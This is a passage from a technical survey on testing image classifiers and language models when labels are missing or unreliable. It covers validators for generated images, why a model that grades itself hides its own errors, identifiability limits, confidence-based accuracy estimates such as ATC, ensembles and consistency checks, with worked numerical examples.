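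ImageNet caused the opposite problem in Riccio and Tonella's study, where both reconstruction-based validators accepted all 80 generated images, including the six that people had agreed were invalid. The validators' autoencoders had learned from such varied photographs that they could rebuild almost any combination of colours and textures. DeepSVDD failed on ImageNet because even photographs of a single class vary so much that their points form several separate clusters. One sphere cannot enclose all the clusters without also enclosing many invalid images.

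### Valid images with wrong labels

Even a perfect validator would pass mislabelled images, because it checks only whether an image shows a digit, not whether that digit matches the assigned label. Of the 74 SINVAD house numbers on which people agreed, a perfect validator would reject seven and pass 67, and about 61 of those 67 would have the wrong label. The validators DAIV and SelfOracle passed all 74.

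Filtering out invalid images removes some false alarms. In the benchmark of generative models, a validator that matched people's verdicts would have raised the share of reported failures that were confirmed mistakes from 35% to 54%. The other 46% would be false alarms, and they would be harder to notice because every remaining image would look like it belongs to some class.

DeepNaqqal's training used only whether people had judged each image valid, although they had also said which class they saw. Somebody could train a similar network on those classes, but to decide whether an image still shows a 5, it would have to distinguish a 5 from a 6. It would therefore be a second digit classifier, with errors of its own.

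### Software that checks the label

Two projects from late 2026 do check the label. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), a language model adds an unusual but plausible detail to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A diffusion model draws the new scene, and an object detector, a program that finds named objects in pictures, searches it for a dragonfly. If the detector finds none, the method discards the image. It then keeps the remaining image that is hardest for a separate classifier and adds another detail to that image's caption.

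To test the detector, the researchers generated 699 images without this filter and had people say what each one showed. The detector and the people agreed on 521. The detector rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that did not. It passed at most 600 images (the 521 agreements and these 79), so at least 13% of the images it passed had a wrong label.

Image classifiers' accuracy fell by about 45 percentage points on the new images. Wrong labels at this rate would explain only a small part of the fall, though choosing the hardest image each time probably makes wrong labels more common among the chosen images.

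An image can also have more than one correct label even when the detector finds the labelled object. Many of the added details are themselves objects, such as a hot-air balloon or a chandelier. If the added object has its own class and the classifier names it, that answer may be as good as the assigned label. The detector cannot flag these cases, because the dragonfly is still in the image.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, where a change to either the picture or the wording can alter the correct answer. The program first collects outputs that differ from the known answer to the original question. A second vision-language model then receives the original input with its answer and decides whether the altered input should still have the same answer. It does this before seeing the tested model's output, so that the output cannot influence the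 decision. It then judges whether the output is wrong.

VLTest's judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures. People checked a sample of the confirmed ones and agreed with between 88.8% and 94.6% of them, depending on the group. So about one confirmed failure in ten to twenty was a false alarm. That is a much lower rate than in the studies of image generators, but the figures are not directly comparable because VLTest also filters out changes likely to alter the answer before it runs the model under test.

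The judge's task is easier than labelling a new image from scratch, but only when the generated input has a labelled original to compare it with. Some of the 18.3% of suspected failures that the judge did not confirm may have been real mistakes, and a high rate of agreement on the confirmed failures does not show how many.

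## Why a classifier cannot grade inputs it has labelled itself

Generators lose labels, people are expensive, and programs that check labels make mistakes of their own. The classifier under test costs nothing extra and is often very accurate, so testers may be tempted to let it supply the labels. Suppose a tester runs a classifier f on a new image x and stores the output as the assigned label, so that y = f(x). The suite reports a failure when f(x) ≠ y. Because y is f(x), this condition becomes

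f(x) ≠ f(x),

which is false for every x. The measured accuracy is therefore 100%, whether the classifier is excellent, poor or outputs 3 for every image.

The classifier's true error rate, e, lies between |r − λ| and r + λ, where r is the reported failure rate and λ is the share of wrong labels. When the classifier labels its own test inputs, r is zero, so e = λ, but the tester knows neither value.

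Some classifiers can give different outputs for the same input. A self-labelled test of such a classifier can fail, but the failure only shows that the classifier is inconsistent. Either answer may be right, or neither.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

A tester could also look at the classifier's confidence, the activity of its neurons or its outputs for altered copies of each image, but none of these is enough by itself. For example, people in some countries write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and readers elsewhere may take it for a 7. Suppose a classifier reads 100 images, 20 of which show this shape, and outputs 7 for all 20.

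| Images | Classifier's output | True label in world A | True label in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 clear digits | the correct digit | the same digit | the same digit |
| 20 digits with a long upstroke | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 80% |

The two worlds differ only in how the local people write and read digits. The images have the same pixels and f is the same program, so its outputs, confidences and internal activity are also the same. Any calculation that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate for both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. More unlabelled images of the same kind do not help.

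A tester who knows which country the images come from can tell the worlds apart, because the country provides information about the true labels that f's outputs do not contain.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a related result for a single unreliable labeller, which could be a person or a program. Suppose a classifier is 60% confident that each image in a group shows a dog, and the labeller marks 60% of the group as dogs. If the labeller is perfect, the classifier's confidence is right. But the labels would also be 60% dogs if only half the images showed dogs and the labeller marked 90% of those and 30% of the others as dogs (45% + 15%). In that case, the classifier's confidence would be ten percentage points too high. The labels fit both explanations, and knowing that the labeller does better than chance does not rule out either one.

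### Accuracy on new data without new labels

Testers usually also have some labelled examples, such as the images the developers held out from training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these are enough to work out a classifier's accuracy on new data. It assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs with each label in the old data, pₛ(x, y), and how often each input occurs in the new data, pₜ(x). The tester lacks only the new data's labelling rule, pₜ(y | x), which gives the probability that an input x has the label y.

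A quantity is *identifiable* if the available information is compatible with only one value of it. Without further assumptions, the accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if the labelling rule is (Proposition 1 of the paper).

The proof uses two classes, 0 and 1. If only one labelling rule is possible, the tester can calculate any classifier's error by comparing its outputs with the rule and averaging over the inputs. If two rules, P and Q, both fit everything the tester knows but disagree on some inputs in the new data, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that is worse under P than under Q. It outputs 0 wherever P gives label 1 a higher probability than Q does, and 1 wherever P gives label 1 a lower probability than Q does. The tester has the same information under both rules, so cannot work out which error rate is the real one.

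The proof chooses a classifier whose accuracy differs under the two rules, P and Q. Another classifier may have the same accuracy under both, so a tester can sometimes know one classifier's accuracy without knowing the rule. But a method that works for every classifier requires the rule, and anyone who has the rule can build the best possible classifier by choosing the most probable label for each input. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier. Dunn and colleagues similarly remark that nobody would need to train f if they had the function O.

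Two common assumptions make the accuracy identifiable again. Under *covariate shift*, inputs become more or less frequent, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The old data must also include every kind of input found in the new data. Under *label shift*, classes become more or less frequent, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

The two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. Suppose the old data contains 500 images of a 1 and 500 of a 7. All the 7s and 100 of the 1s have a long upstroke. The classifier outputs 7 for every image with a long upstroke and 1 for everything else, so it makes 100 mistakes. In a new set of 1,000 unlabelled images, 800 have a long upstroke.

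- Under covariate shift, one long upstroke in six is still a 1, as in the old data. The classifier makes about 133 mistakes, an error rate of 13.3%.
- Under label shift, a fifth of the 1s still have a long upstroke. The 200 images without one must therefore come from a total of 250 1s, and the classifier misreads the other 50. The error rate is 5%.

If neither assumption holds, all 800 long upstrokes could be 1s, or none of them could. Garg and colleagues conclude in Corollary 1 that no method of estimating accuracy, including their own average thresholded confidence, works for every kind of shift. They also state that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier in their example. That claim is too strong because of a sign error in the derivation, but one classifier with two different error rates is enough for the corollary.

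Covariate shift and label shift are both poor assumptions for generated tests. Testers often generate inputs because the labelled data contains nothing like them, which violates covariate shift. A search for images that confuse the classifier changes what each class looks like, which violates label shift.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that may return a set of labels, such as "wolf or husky". For every class, the set should contain the true label with a given probability, say 90%. A classifier can always achieve this by returning every label, but that is useless. The paper constructs two labelling rules that fit the same old data and the same new inputs but require different sets. Without new labels, a method that is reliable under both rules must return needlessly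 large sets under one of them. More unlabelled inputs do not reduce this excess.

### Filtering images with the classifier under test

Self-labelling is usually less obvious than storing f(x) as the correct answer. For example, a tester might ask a generative model for images of dogs, notice that some show something else, and use f to remove them. Suppose the model produces 1,000 images, of which 950 show dogs. The classifier outputs "dog" for 900 of these 950 images and for 5 of the other 50.

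| Images kept | Number | Correctly labelled | Reported failures | Dogs that f missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95 | 50 | 90.5% |
| those that people call a dog | 950 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 94.7% |
| those that f calls a dog | 905 | 99.4% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The filter raises the share of correct labels from 95.0% to 99.4%, as the tester wanted. A tester who checks a random sample of the remaining images will probably find nothing wrong. But the filter has discarded all 50 dogs that f failed to recognise, which are the true failures the test was supposed to find. Some of the five wrongly labelled images that remain may show another animal, such as a cat, and the suite counts f's mistake of calling it a dog as a pass.

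The score would be 100% for any classifier. One that recognised only 300 of the dogs would keep about 300 images and get all of them "right". The number of discarded images varies between classifiers, but it does not show how good a classifier is. The 95 images discarded here are 50 missed dogs and 45 bad images. The same number could have been 95 missed dogs or 95 bad images, and only someone who looks at the images can tell.

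### Less visible forms of self-labelling

Maryam and colleagues' test generator includes a filter of this kind, which drops every seed that the classifier does not assign to the requested class. This suits a search meant to turn a correct output into a wrong one, and the search can still find failures among the altered images. But a clear picture of a pizza that the classifier mislabels before any alteration is already a failed test, and the generator discards it.

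For pizzas made by the diffusion model, the program dropped 27 of 100 seeds. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet is 75%, so if pizzas are about as hard as other classes, it might have rejected about as many even if every image had been a perfect pizza. The 27 images could be mostly bad pizzas or mostly good ones that the classifier got wrong. The filter can also let bad images through, as people found when they checked BigGAN's seeds.

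If the classifier supplies the seed's label, a wrong label can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the classifier misreads a clear 5 as a 6, and the tester stores 6 as the seed's label. The search then looks for an altered image that the classifier labels as anything other than 6. If a small change makes the classifier output 5, the suite reports a failure even though 5 is the correct label.

A tester can also use the classifier to steer the generator. Dunn and colleagues use it to steer BigGAN away from the requested class, but they choose that class before the search begins, so the label does not depend on f. If a tester instead steered towards the requested class, adjusting each image until f output "dog", every finished image would pass, just as with filtering.

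Self-labelling is hardest to notice when the labels come from a second model that has learned from f. Suppose f makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 images, and a network trained on f's outputs repeats 45 of them. Comparing the two can reveal only the other five. A network trained on the same images as f may share fewer mistakes, but it can still learn the same errors from those images' labels. A similar problem arises when two models share features, as the text filter AEON and the classifiers in its evaluation do.

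Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *CNS-Bench*, which tests ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures with increasing amounts of snow, fog and other changes. They left ImageNet-trained models out of the filter that removes pictures without the requested object. Their filter combines CLIP, which compares images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images.

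Even a filter that has not learned from the classifier's training data can make the classifier look better than it is. Dünkel and colleagues checked two filters against human labels. The first, which used only CLIP to compare each picture with its text, removed 90% of the pictures without the object, but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to recognise, so a ResNet-50 classifier seemed to lose less accuracy than it did on the pictures people had approved. The second, a combined filter, removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones, and the classifier's results were close to those on the approved pictures.

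The generator in this benchmark was less independent than the filter. To make its pictures resemble ImageNet, the researchers had the diffusion model learn a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered generated pictures rose from 68% to 74%. Much of this gain may reflect better pictures, but the generator could also have learned some of ImageNet's peculiarities.

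An independent filter also makes mistakes. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes three generated "flutes" that were obviously wrong to people. CLIP gave them scores of 0.263 to 0.285, above the 0.249 needed to place a real photograph in the top 30% of those retrieved for "flute". If the classifier under test also uses CLIP's features, it may well accept the same images, and the tests would pass.

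A tester can find hidden self-labelling by imagining that f is replaced with a different classifier. If any of the assigned labels would change, the labels depend on f. The tester should also check whether a filter would remove different images, because a filter that depends on f can hide failures even when the labels come from elsewhere.

### Using the classifier only to choose inputs

A tester can safely use the classifier under test to choose which inputs to label, if the labels come from a reliable source. For example, a program can pick the 200 images on which the classifier is least certain and have people label them. If people label an image as a 4 and the classifier outputs 9, the mistake is real, no matter why the program picked that image.

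Byun and colleagues' generator uses the uncertainty of the classifier f to guide its search, but labels each input with the class that the program requested. The label therefore does not depend on f's output, although it can still be wrong.

The failure rate among chosen inputs depends on how they were chosen, so it is not the classifier's error rate. In Byun and colleagues' digit tests, the same classifier's output differed from the label for about 30% of the images found by the search, but for only 0.3% of those drawn at random. Choosing inputs on which f is uncertain makes failures easier to find. Choosing only inputs on which f agrees with the label excludes every failure. The dog filter does this, although its labels come from the generator.

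### Why high accuracy does not help

Labels from a very accurate classifier can be useful for many purposes, such as testing a much weaker classifier or estimating how many images in a collection show dogs. If f is right 99% of the time, then 99% of its labels are right, and people and generative models often do worse.

A classifier f's own labels are useless for testing f, because the wrong labels belong to exactly the inputs that f misclassifies. Suppose f misclassifies 100 of 10,000 images. If f also supplies the labels, the test suite reports none of these mistakes. Labels from a source that is wrong 5% of the time make a far better test, even though they are less accurate, as long as the source's errors are unrelated to f's. The suite then reports about 95 of the 100 mistakes and about 495 false alarms, so someone has to check about 590 images to find the real failures.

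Keeping only the labels in which f is most confident still gives a score of 100%, because those labels are also f's outputs. They are probably more accurate, but the filter tends to remove the images f is uncertain about, where mistakes are most likely.

The 99% figure usually comes from held-out images that people have labelled, so it describes how f performs on images like those. A tester who assumes the same accuracy for generated images is assuming what the test was supposed to measure.

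### Retraining on self-assigned labels

Developers sometimes use f's outputs as training labels, a method called *self-training* or *pseudo-labelling*. This can improve a classifier, although the labels contain no outside information about the new inputs. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) show in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that it may also leave every prediction unchanged. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its disagreement with the labels, but f already agrees with every label it has assigned. For a classifier that outputs the sign of w·x + b, training can reduce the remaining loss by multiplying w and b by a large number, which makes the classifier more confident without changing its predictions.

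Training can also strengthen existing mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes how image classifiers learn their own wrong predictions and become more confident in them, which makes the mistakes harder to correct later. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*.

Self-training works best when most of the self-assigned labels are right and something prevents the classifier from just reproducing its existing predictions. Kumar and colleagues tested it on the task of telling whether students were male or female from school photographs taken over many decades. A classifier trained on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining on its own labels for the later photographs raised this to 77%. When the researchers instead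 retrained it in steps, through unlabelled photographs from the years in between, accuracy reached 84%.

The gradual method works because each step is small enough for the classifier to label most of the next photographs correctly. It also needs *regularisation*, which here discourages large values of w and so prevents the classifier from just scaling up its old answers. Without it, accuracy was again only 77%. Errors can also accumulate, and in one of the paper's examples they grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues could measure the improvement only because the photographs already had labels, which they had withheld from training.

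With language models, developers often ask the same question many times and use the most common answer as the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why this label can be wrong. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single answer is right and m the number of answers. The probability that the sample's majority differs from the model's usual answer is at most

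e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

Collecting more answers therefore solves the first problem but makes the second worse. If a single answer is right 40% of the time (ρ = 40%), the majority of 101 answers is right at most 13% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that without outside supervision, a wrong answer the model gives consistently can look highly reliable.

In one experiment, they retrained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on its majority answers to 30 competition math problems. Almost all these answers were wrong. During training, the model's answers to each problem became nearly unanimous, while its accuracy fell to zero. Results were better on an easier set of problems, where the majority was right more often. After training, another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, still solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority answers had got right, as well as some that they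 had got wrong.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared a model trained on fixed labels, taken from the original model's majority answers, with one that kept producing new labels during training. The model with fixed labels performed about as well, and its training was more stable. Fixed labels prevent the model from reinforcing its latest mistakes, but they don't correct the original model's wrong answers.

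Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, studied the effect with charts, for which a program can calculate the exact answers. They drew each chart in eight styles, asked a model that reads both images and text the same question about each version, and retrained it on its majority answers. They did this five times. On chart types left out of the training, the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points, but the model's answers agreed with one another more after every run. A tester without the correct answers could have mistaken the greater agreement for an improvement. The experiment covers only one model and one way of generating charts, and an earlier study by Kaya and colleagues reported gains from a similar method on ordinary images.

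## What one classifier's outputs reveal without labels

Self-labelling hides every mistake, but a tester can still use a classifier's outputs to prove that some of its answers are wrong. Suppose the tester slightly brightens an image x of a digit to get t(x), which has the same true label. If the classifier f outputs 5 for one image and 6 for the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing which digit the images show.

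*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses metamorphic relations in this way for tasks where people cannot judge the answers, such as evaluating a chess position.

### Counting the errors that disagreements prove

Suppose a tester runs f on N pairs of this kind, with no image in more than one pair, and f gives different answers within a share d of them. Each of these dN pairs contains at least one error. The two members of all the pairs together receive 2N answers, so the average error rate over originals and altered images is at least

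d/2.

If f's answers disagree in 120 of 1,000 pairs, at least 120 of its 2,000 answers (6%) are wrong. With ten classes, both answers in any pair can be wrong, whether they agree or not, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

The proof relies on something the tester knows about t, namely that it keeps the true label. If t changes the label in a share λ of the pairs, up to λN of the disagreements may consist of two correct answers. The minimum then falls to

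(d − λ)/2.

With λ at 2%, the 120 disagreements prove only 100 errors, or 5%. If λ is as large as d, they prove no errors. The classifier's outputs do not reveal λ, so somebody has to look at some of the pairs to estimate it.

The bound also does not show whether the errors are on the originals or the altered images. A tester may know from held-out data that f misclassifies about 2% of the originals, so mistakes on the originals can account for at most 20 of the 120 disagreements. If t keeps every label, f must have misclassified the altered image in the other 100 pairs, and its error rate on altered images is at least 10%.

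Several variants of one image can reveal more errors than a single pair can. The variants share a true label, so all correct answers must be the same. If there are m variants and the largest group of identical answers has g members, at least m − g answers are wrong. Suppose f answers 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 3 for eight variants of an image. At least three of these answers are wrong. If the image shows a 6, six are wrong, and if it shows an 8, all eight are.

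Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning. The program rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In about 180 of 200,000 random positions, its ratings of two equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. The researchers used only rules that always hold, so each clear violation is a real error, and accepted that they would miss other errors.

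A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So when a search chooses the pairs, d/2 is a minimum for those pairs, not for ordinary inputs.

### Consistent mistakes

If a program outputs 3 for every image, its outputs never contradict each other, so its bound is zero. A relation that changes the correct answer, such as turning a 6 into a 9, can reveal its errors.

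A classifier might classify every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7. It would probably still do so after a tester brightened the digit, moved it by two pixels or rotated it slightly. The more firmly a classifier has learned such an error, the less likely these changes are to reveal it.

Larger language models do not necessarily make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then drew 15 more answers to each question with some randomness. They call a model's main answer a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and all 15 other answers have the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which are now several generations old, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

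Tan and colleagues then tried to detect the errors by measuring how much the sampled answers varied. This measure rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors, but only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones. Guessing would give 50%. The low figures were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. But small networks trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 75% to 86%, compared with 86% to 96% on inconsistent ones.

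### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence contains more information than its answer alone. The last layer of a network produces a number zᵢ for each class i, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The largest of these values is the confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A tester could estimate a calibrated classifier's accuracy on new images by averaging its confidence on them.

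Neural networks are often overconfident, however. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was above 80% for 63% of its wrong answers.

*Temperature scaling*, a common correction, divides every zᵢ by the same number T. The tester uses labelled images to choose T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class ranks first.

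A single T can make confidence less accurate for rare classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that a classifier trained on unbalanced data tends to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In real-world classification tasks, its accuracy estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods. Like temperature scaling, it needs labelled images, and a correction that fits those images may not fit new ones.

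### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of change, also proposed one that often works. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) uses labelled images from the original source to find a threshold τ, such that the share of those images with a confidence below τ equals the share that f gets wrong. The estimated error rate on new images is the share with a confidence below the same τ. If s(x) is the confidence, Pₛ a share of the old images and Pₜ a share of the new ones, then

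Pₛ(s(x) < τ) = Pₛ(f(x) ≠ O(x)),

estimated error = Pₜ(s(x) < τ).

Suppose f misclassifies two of ten labelled images, and its confidence in the ten answers is 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. Its average confidence is 0.862, although only 80% of the answers are right. ATC instead sets τ at, say, 0.75, so that f's confidence is below τ for two images, the same as the number of errors. If f's confidence is below 0.75 for 130 of 1,000 new images, ATC estimates an error rate of 13%.

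The two images below the threshold τ may not be the two that f got wrong, because mistakes above τ can offset correct answers below it. The estimate for new images is exactly right when these two groups are again the same size, which a tester cannot check without labels.

Garg and colleagues found that ATC estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. ATC here uses negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to measure confidence. *Living-17* and *Nonliving-26* are sets of ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories.

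| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or drawn in other styles | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially damaged | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Digits from other collections than MNIST | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but an estimate off by 18 points is of little use to a tester who wants to know whether a classifier is right 75% or 90% of the time. The largest errors occurred when the new images showed kinds of animal or object missing from the labelled data, and test generators are often meant to produce such unfamiliar inputs.

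### Inputs found by a search

Generated tests cause a further problem for ATC, because many of the searches that produce them act directly on the classifier's confidence. Maryam and colleagues' search stops as soon as another class overtakes the expected one. The two leading classes are then almost tied, so neither can have a confidence much above 50%. With a threshold of 0.75, ATC would estimate a 100% error rate on these images, but people confirmed only 35% of this search's reported failures as real mistakes.

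Some generators use confidence to choose seeds that are more likely to lead to failures. *Callisto* (Udeshi, Jiang and Chattopadhyay, 2019) selects images that f classifies correctly but with high entropy, meaning that f spreads its confidence over several classes. It then shifts, rotates or distorts them. On the house numbers in SVHN, shifting caused errors on 54% of the high-entropy images and 3% of those f was most confident about. But if ATC's threshold were at the entropy level that Callisto uses, ATC would estimate an error rate of 100% for the unaltered seeds, all of which f had classified correctly.

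A search can also make a classifier more confident in its mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes an attack that changes each pixel slightly to strengthen a wrong class. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, the classifier was more confident on a random original image than on a random attacked one only 37% of the time. At 8/255, this fell to 2%. ATC would treat most of these attacked images as the least likely in the suite to be misclassified.

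Consistency was more reliable in the same experiments. Further small alterations changed the classifier's output more easily on attacked images than on originals. When images were ranked by how easily their output changed, an attacked image ranked as more suspicious than an original 83% of the time for attacks of size 2/255 and 73% for attacks of size 8/255. Attacks designed to fool the classifier while also keeping its output stable rarely achieved both, though the researchers did not test stronger attacks of this kind.

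The patterns of confidence that a tester might use to identify bad inputs depend on the tool that generated the inputs. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (2020) found that inputs from existing tools followed specific patterns of uncertainty, while the paper's own search program produced inputs with different patterns.

### Ensembles that learn to disagree

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tries to find a classifier's mistakes by training other networks to disagree with it. The method trains several networks on the labelled data and runs them on the new images. If their majority answer differs from the classifier's, it marks the image as a suspected error and provisionally labels it with the majority answer. It then retrains the networks with a small weight on these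 labels, which helps them find further errors. After five rounds, the estimated accuracy is the share of unmarked images.

The researchers prove that the estimate is close to the true accuracy if the networks meet certain conditions. The networks must be right on nearly all the images that f gets right, and keep disagreeing with f on images already marked. On f's remaining mistakes, they must either give the correct answer or disagree among themselves. If they share f's mistakes, as networks trained on the same images may, the program overestimates the accuracy. A tester needs true labels to check most of these conditions.

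The method worked well in 59 experiments. On wildlife photographs, the average confidence was off by 39 percentage points, while the best version of the ensemble, which simply started each network from different random values, was off by 1.5. On digits from different collections, that same version was off by 16 points, and a version that also made the networks represent old and new images in similar ways was off by 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right version requires some prior knowledge of the data.

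Estimating the number of errors was sometimes easier than finding them. On Amazon reviews, the second version's accuracy estimates were off by about 2 points, but its F1 score for identifying individual errors was only 0.43. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of marked inputs that are errors with the share of errors that the program marks.

### Checking the inner layers

A network sometimes represents an image correctly in an inner layer and then gives a wrong final answer. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the second and third layers represented a digit as a 6, but the network's output was 1. Their tool, SelfChecker, raises an alarm when most of a chosen set of layers disagree with the output.

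To find out which class a layer favours, SelfChecker first records the layer's activity for the training images of each class. If v₁ to vₘ are these records for one class, it estimates how typical new activity v is of that class by

(1/mh) Σᵢ K((v − vᵢ)/h),

where K is a bell curve and h sets its width. Activity similar to many of the records gets a high value. The class with the highest value is the layer's answer. SelfChecker uses labelled validation images to decide which layers to consult.

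On four image collections, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. If these rates held for a classifier with a 10% error rate, SelfChecker would raise about 61 correct alarms and 18 false ones per 1,000 images, and miss 39 mistakes. With a 1% error rate, it would raise about 6 correct alarms and 20 false ones. As with wrong labels in a test suite, most alarms are false when the classifier makes few mistakes.

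The method relies on new inputs resembling the training data, which makes it a poor fit for many generated tests. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* that most monitors built from training data share this limit. When they tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and a later tool, DeepInfer, they had difficulty running the tools even on the original data, and more difficulty on other data.

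### Recent tests of label-free estimates

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well a method ranked the models by accuracy. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect, 0 when it is unrelated to the true order and −1 when it is reversed. They called a method effective if it scored above 0.7, which ATC did on 19 of the 29 datasets. However, a method can rank models correctly and still give a wrong estimate of each one's accuracy.

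Most methods did well on some sets of artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had often used. Nine of the ten were effective on damaged CIFAR-10 images, for example. The methods did much worse on many other kinds of change. ATC scored 0.993 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of ImageNet, but 0.503 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier had got them wrong. A test generator selects its inputs in much the same way.

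Only one method was effective on ImageNet-A, with a score of 0.818. It measures how often a classifier keeps its answer when a program alters the image slightly. But it scored −0.786 on chest X-rays of a group of patients on whom classifiers do badly, ranking the models in nearly reverse order. Yu and colleagues suspect that classifiers are overconfident about such groups. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women, and confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

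Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) help explain why damaged images are an easy case in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained classifiers on broad categories and tested them on kinds of object left out of training. A classifier might learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes, then have to recognise a ship as one. On one set of ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

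Su and colleagues compared images of new kinds of object with familiar images damaged enough to cause the same loss of accuracy. The classifiers' confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images and 9.9 on the new kinds of object. Confidence therefore responded more to poor image quality than to unfamiliar content. Recalibrating on familiar kinds of object narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on the new ones but did not close it.

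Some newer methods also use the spread of predictions across classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines this spread with confidence, which could expose a classifier that confidently outputs 3 for every image. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's predictions with the class proportions in its training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the predictions. Such comparisons are informative only if the tester knows roughly how common each class should be. If most of the images from a search are classified as 6, the search may have produced many real 6s or many misread 5s, and the predicted proportions are the same in both cases.

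*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied label-free estimation under strong assumptions about where the distribution shift comes from. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reduces dependence on the classifier under test by adding a second model's predictions, but it still sets its threshold as ATC does, using labelled images from the original source.

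## Language models that write and answer their own test questions

A language model can write a test question, supply the answer key and then answer the question. This is self-labelling, but unlike a classifier tested against its own stored outputs, the model does not automatically score 100%. It writes the key in one run and answers the question in another, and because it usually chooses its words with some randomness, the two answers can differ.

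### What a score on one's own key measures

Suppose a model gives the answer y to a question with probability p(y), both when it writes the key and when it sits the test. If the two runs are independent, the chance that its answer matches its key is

Σ p(y)²,

summed over all possible answers. The correct answer has no special place in this formula, so the score measures how consistently the model answers.

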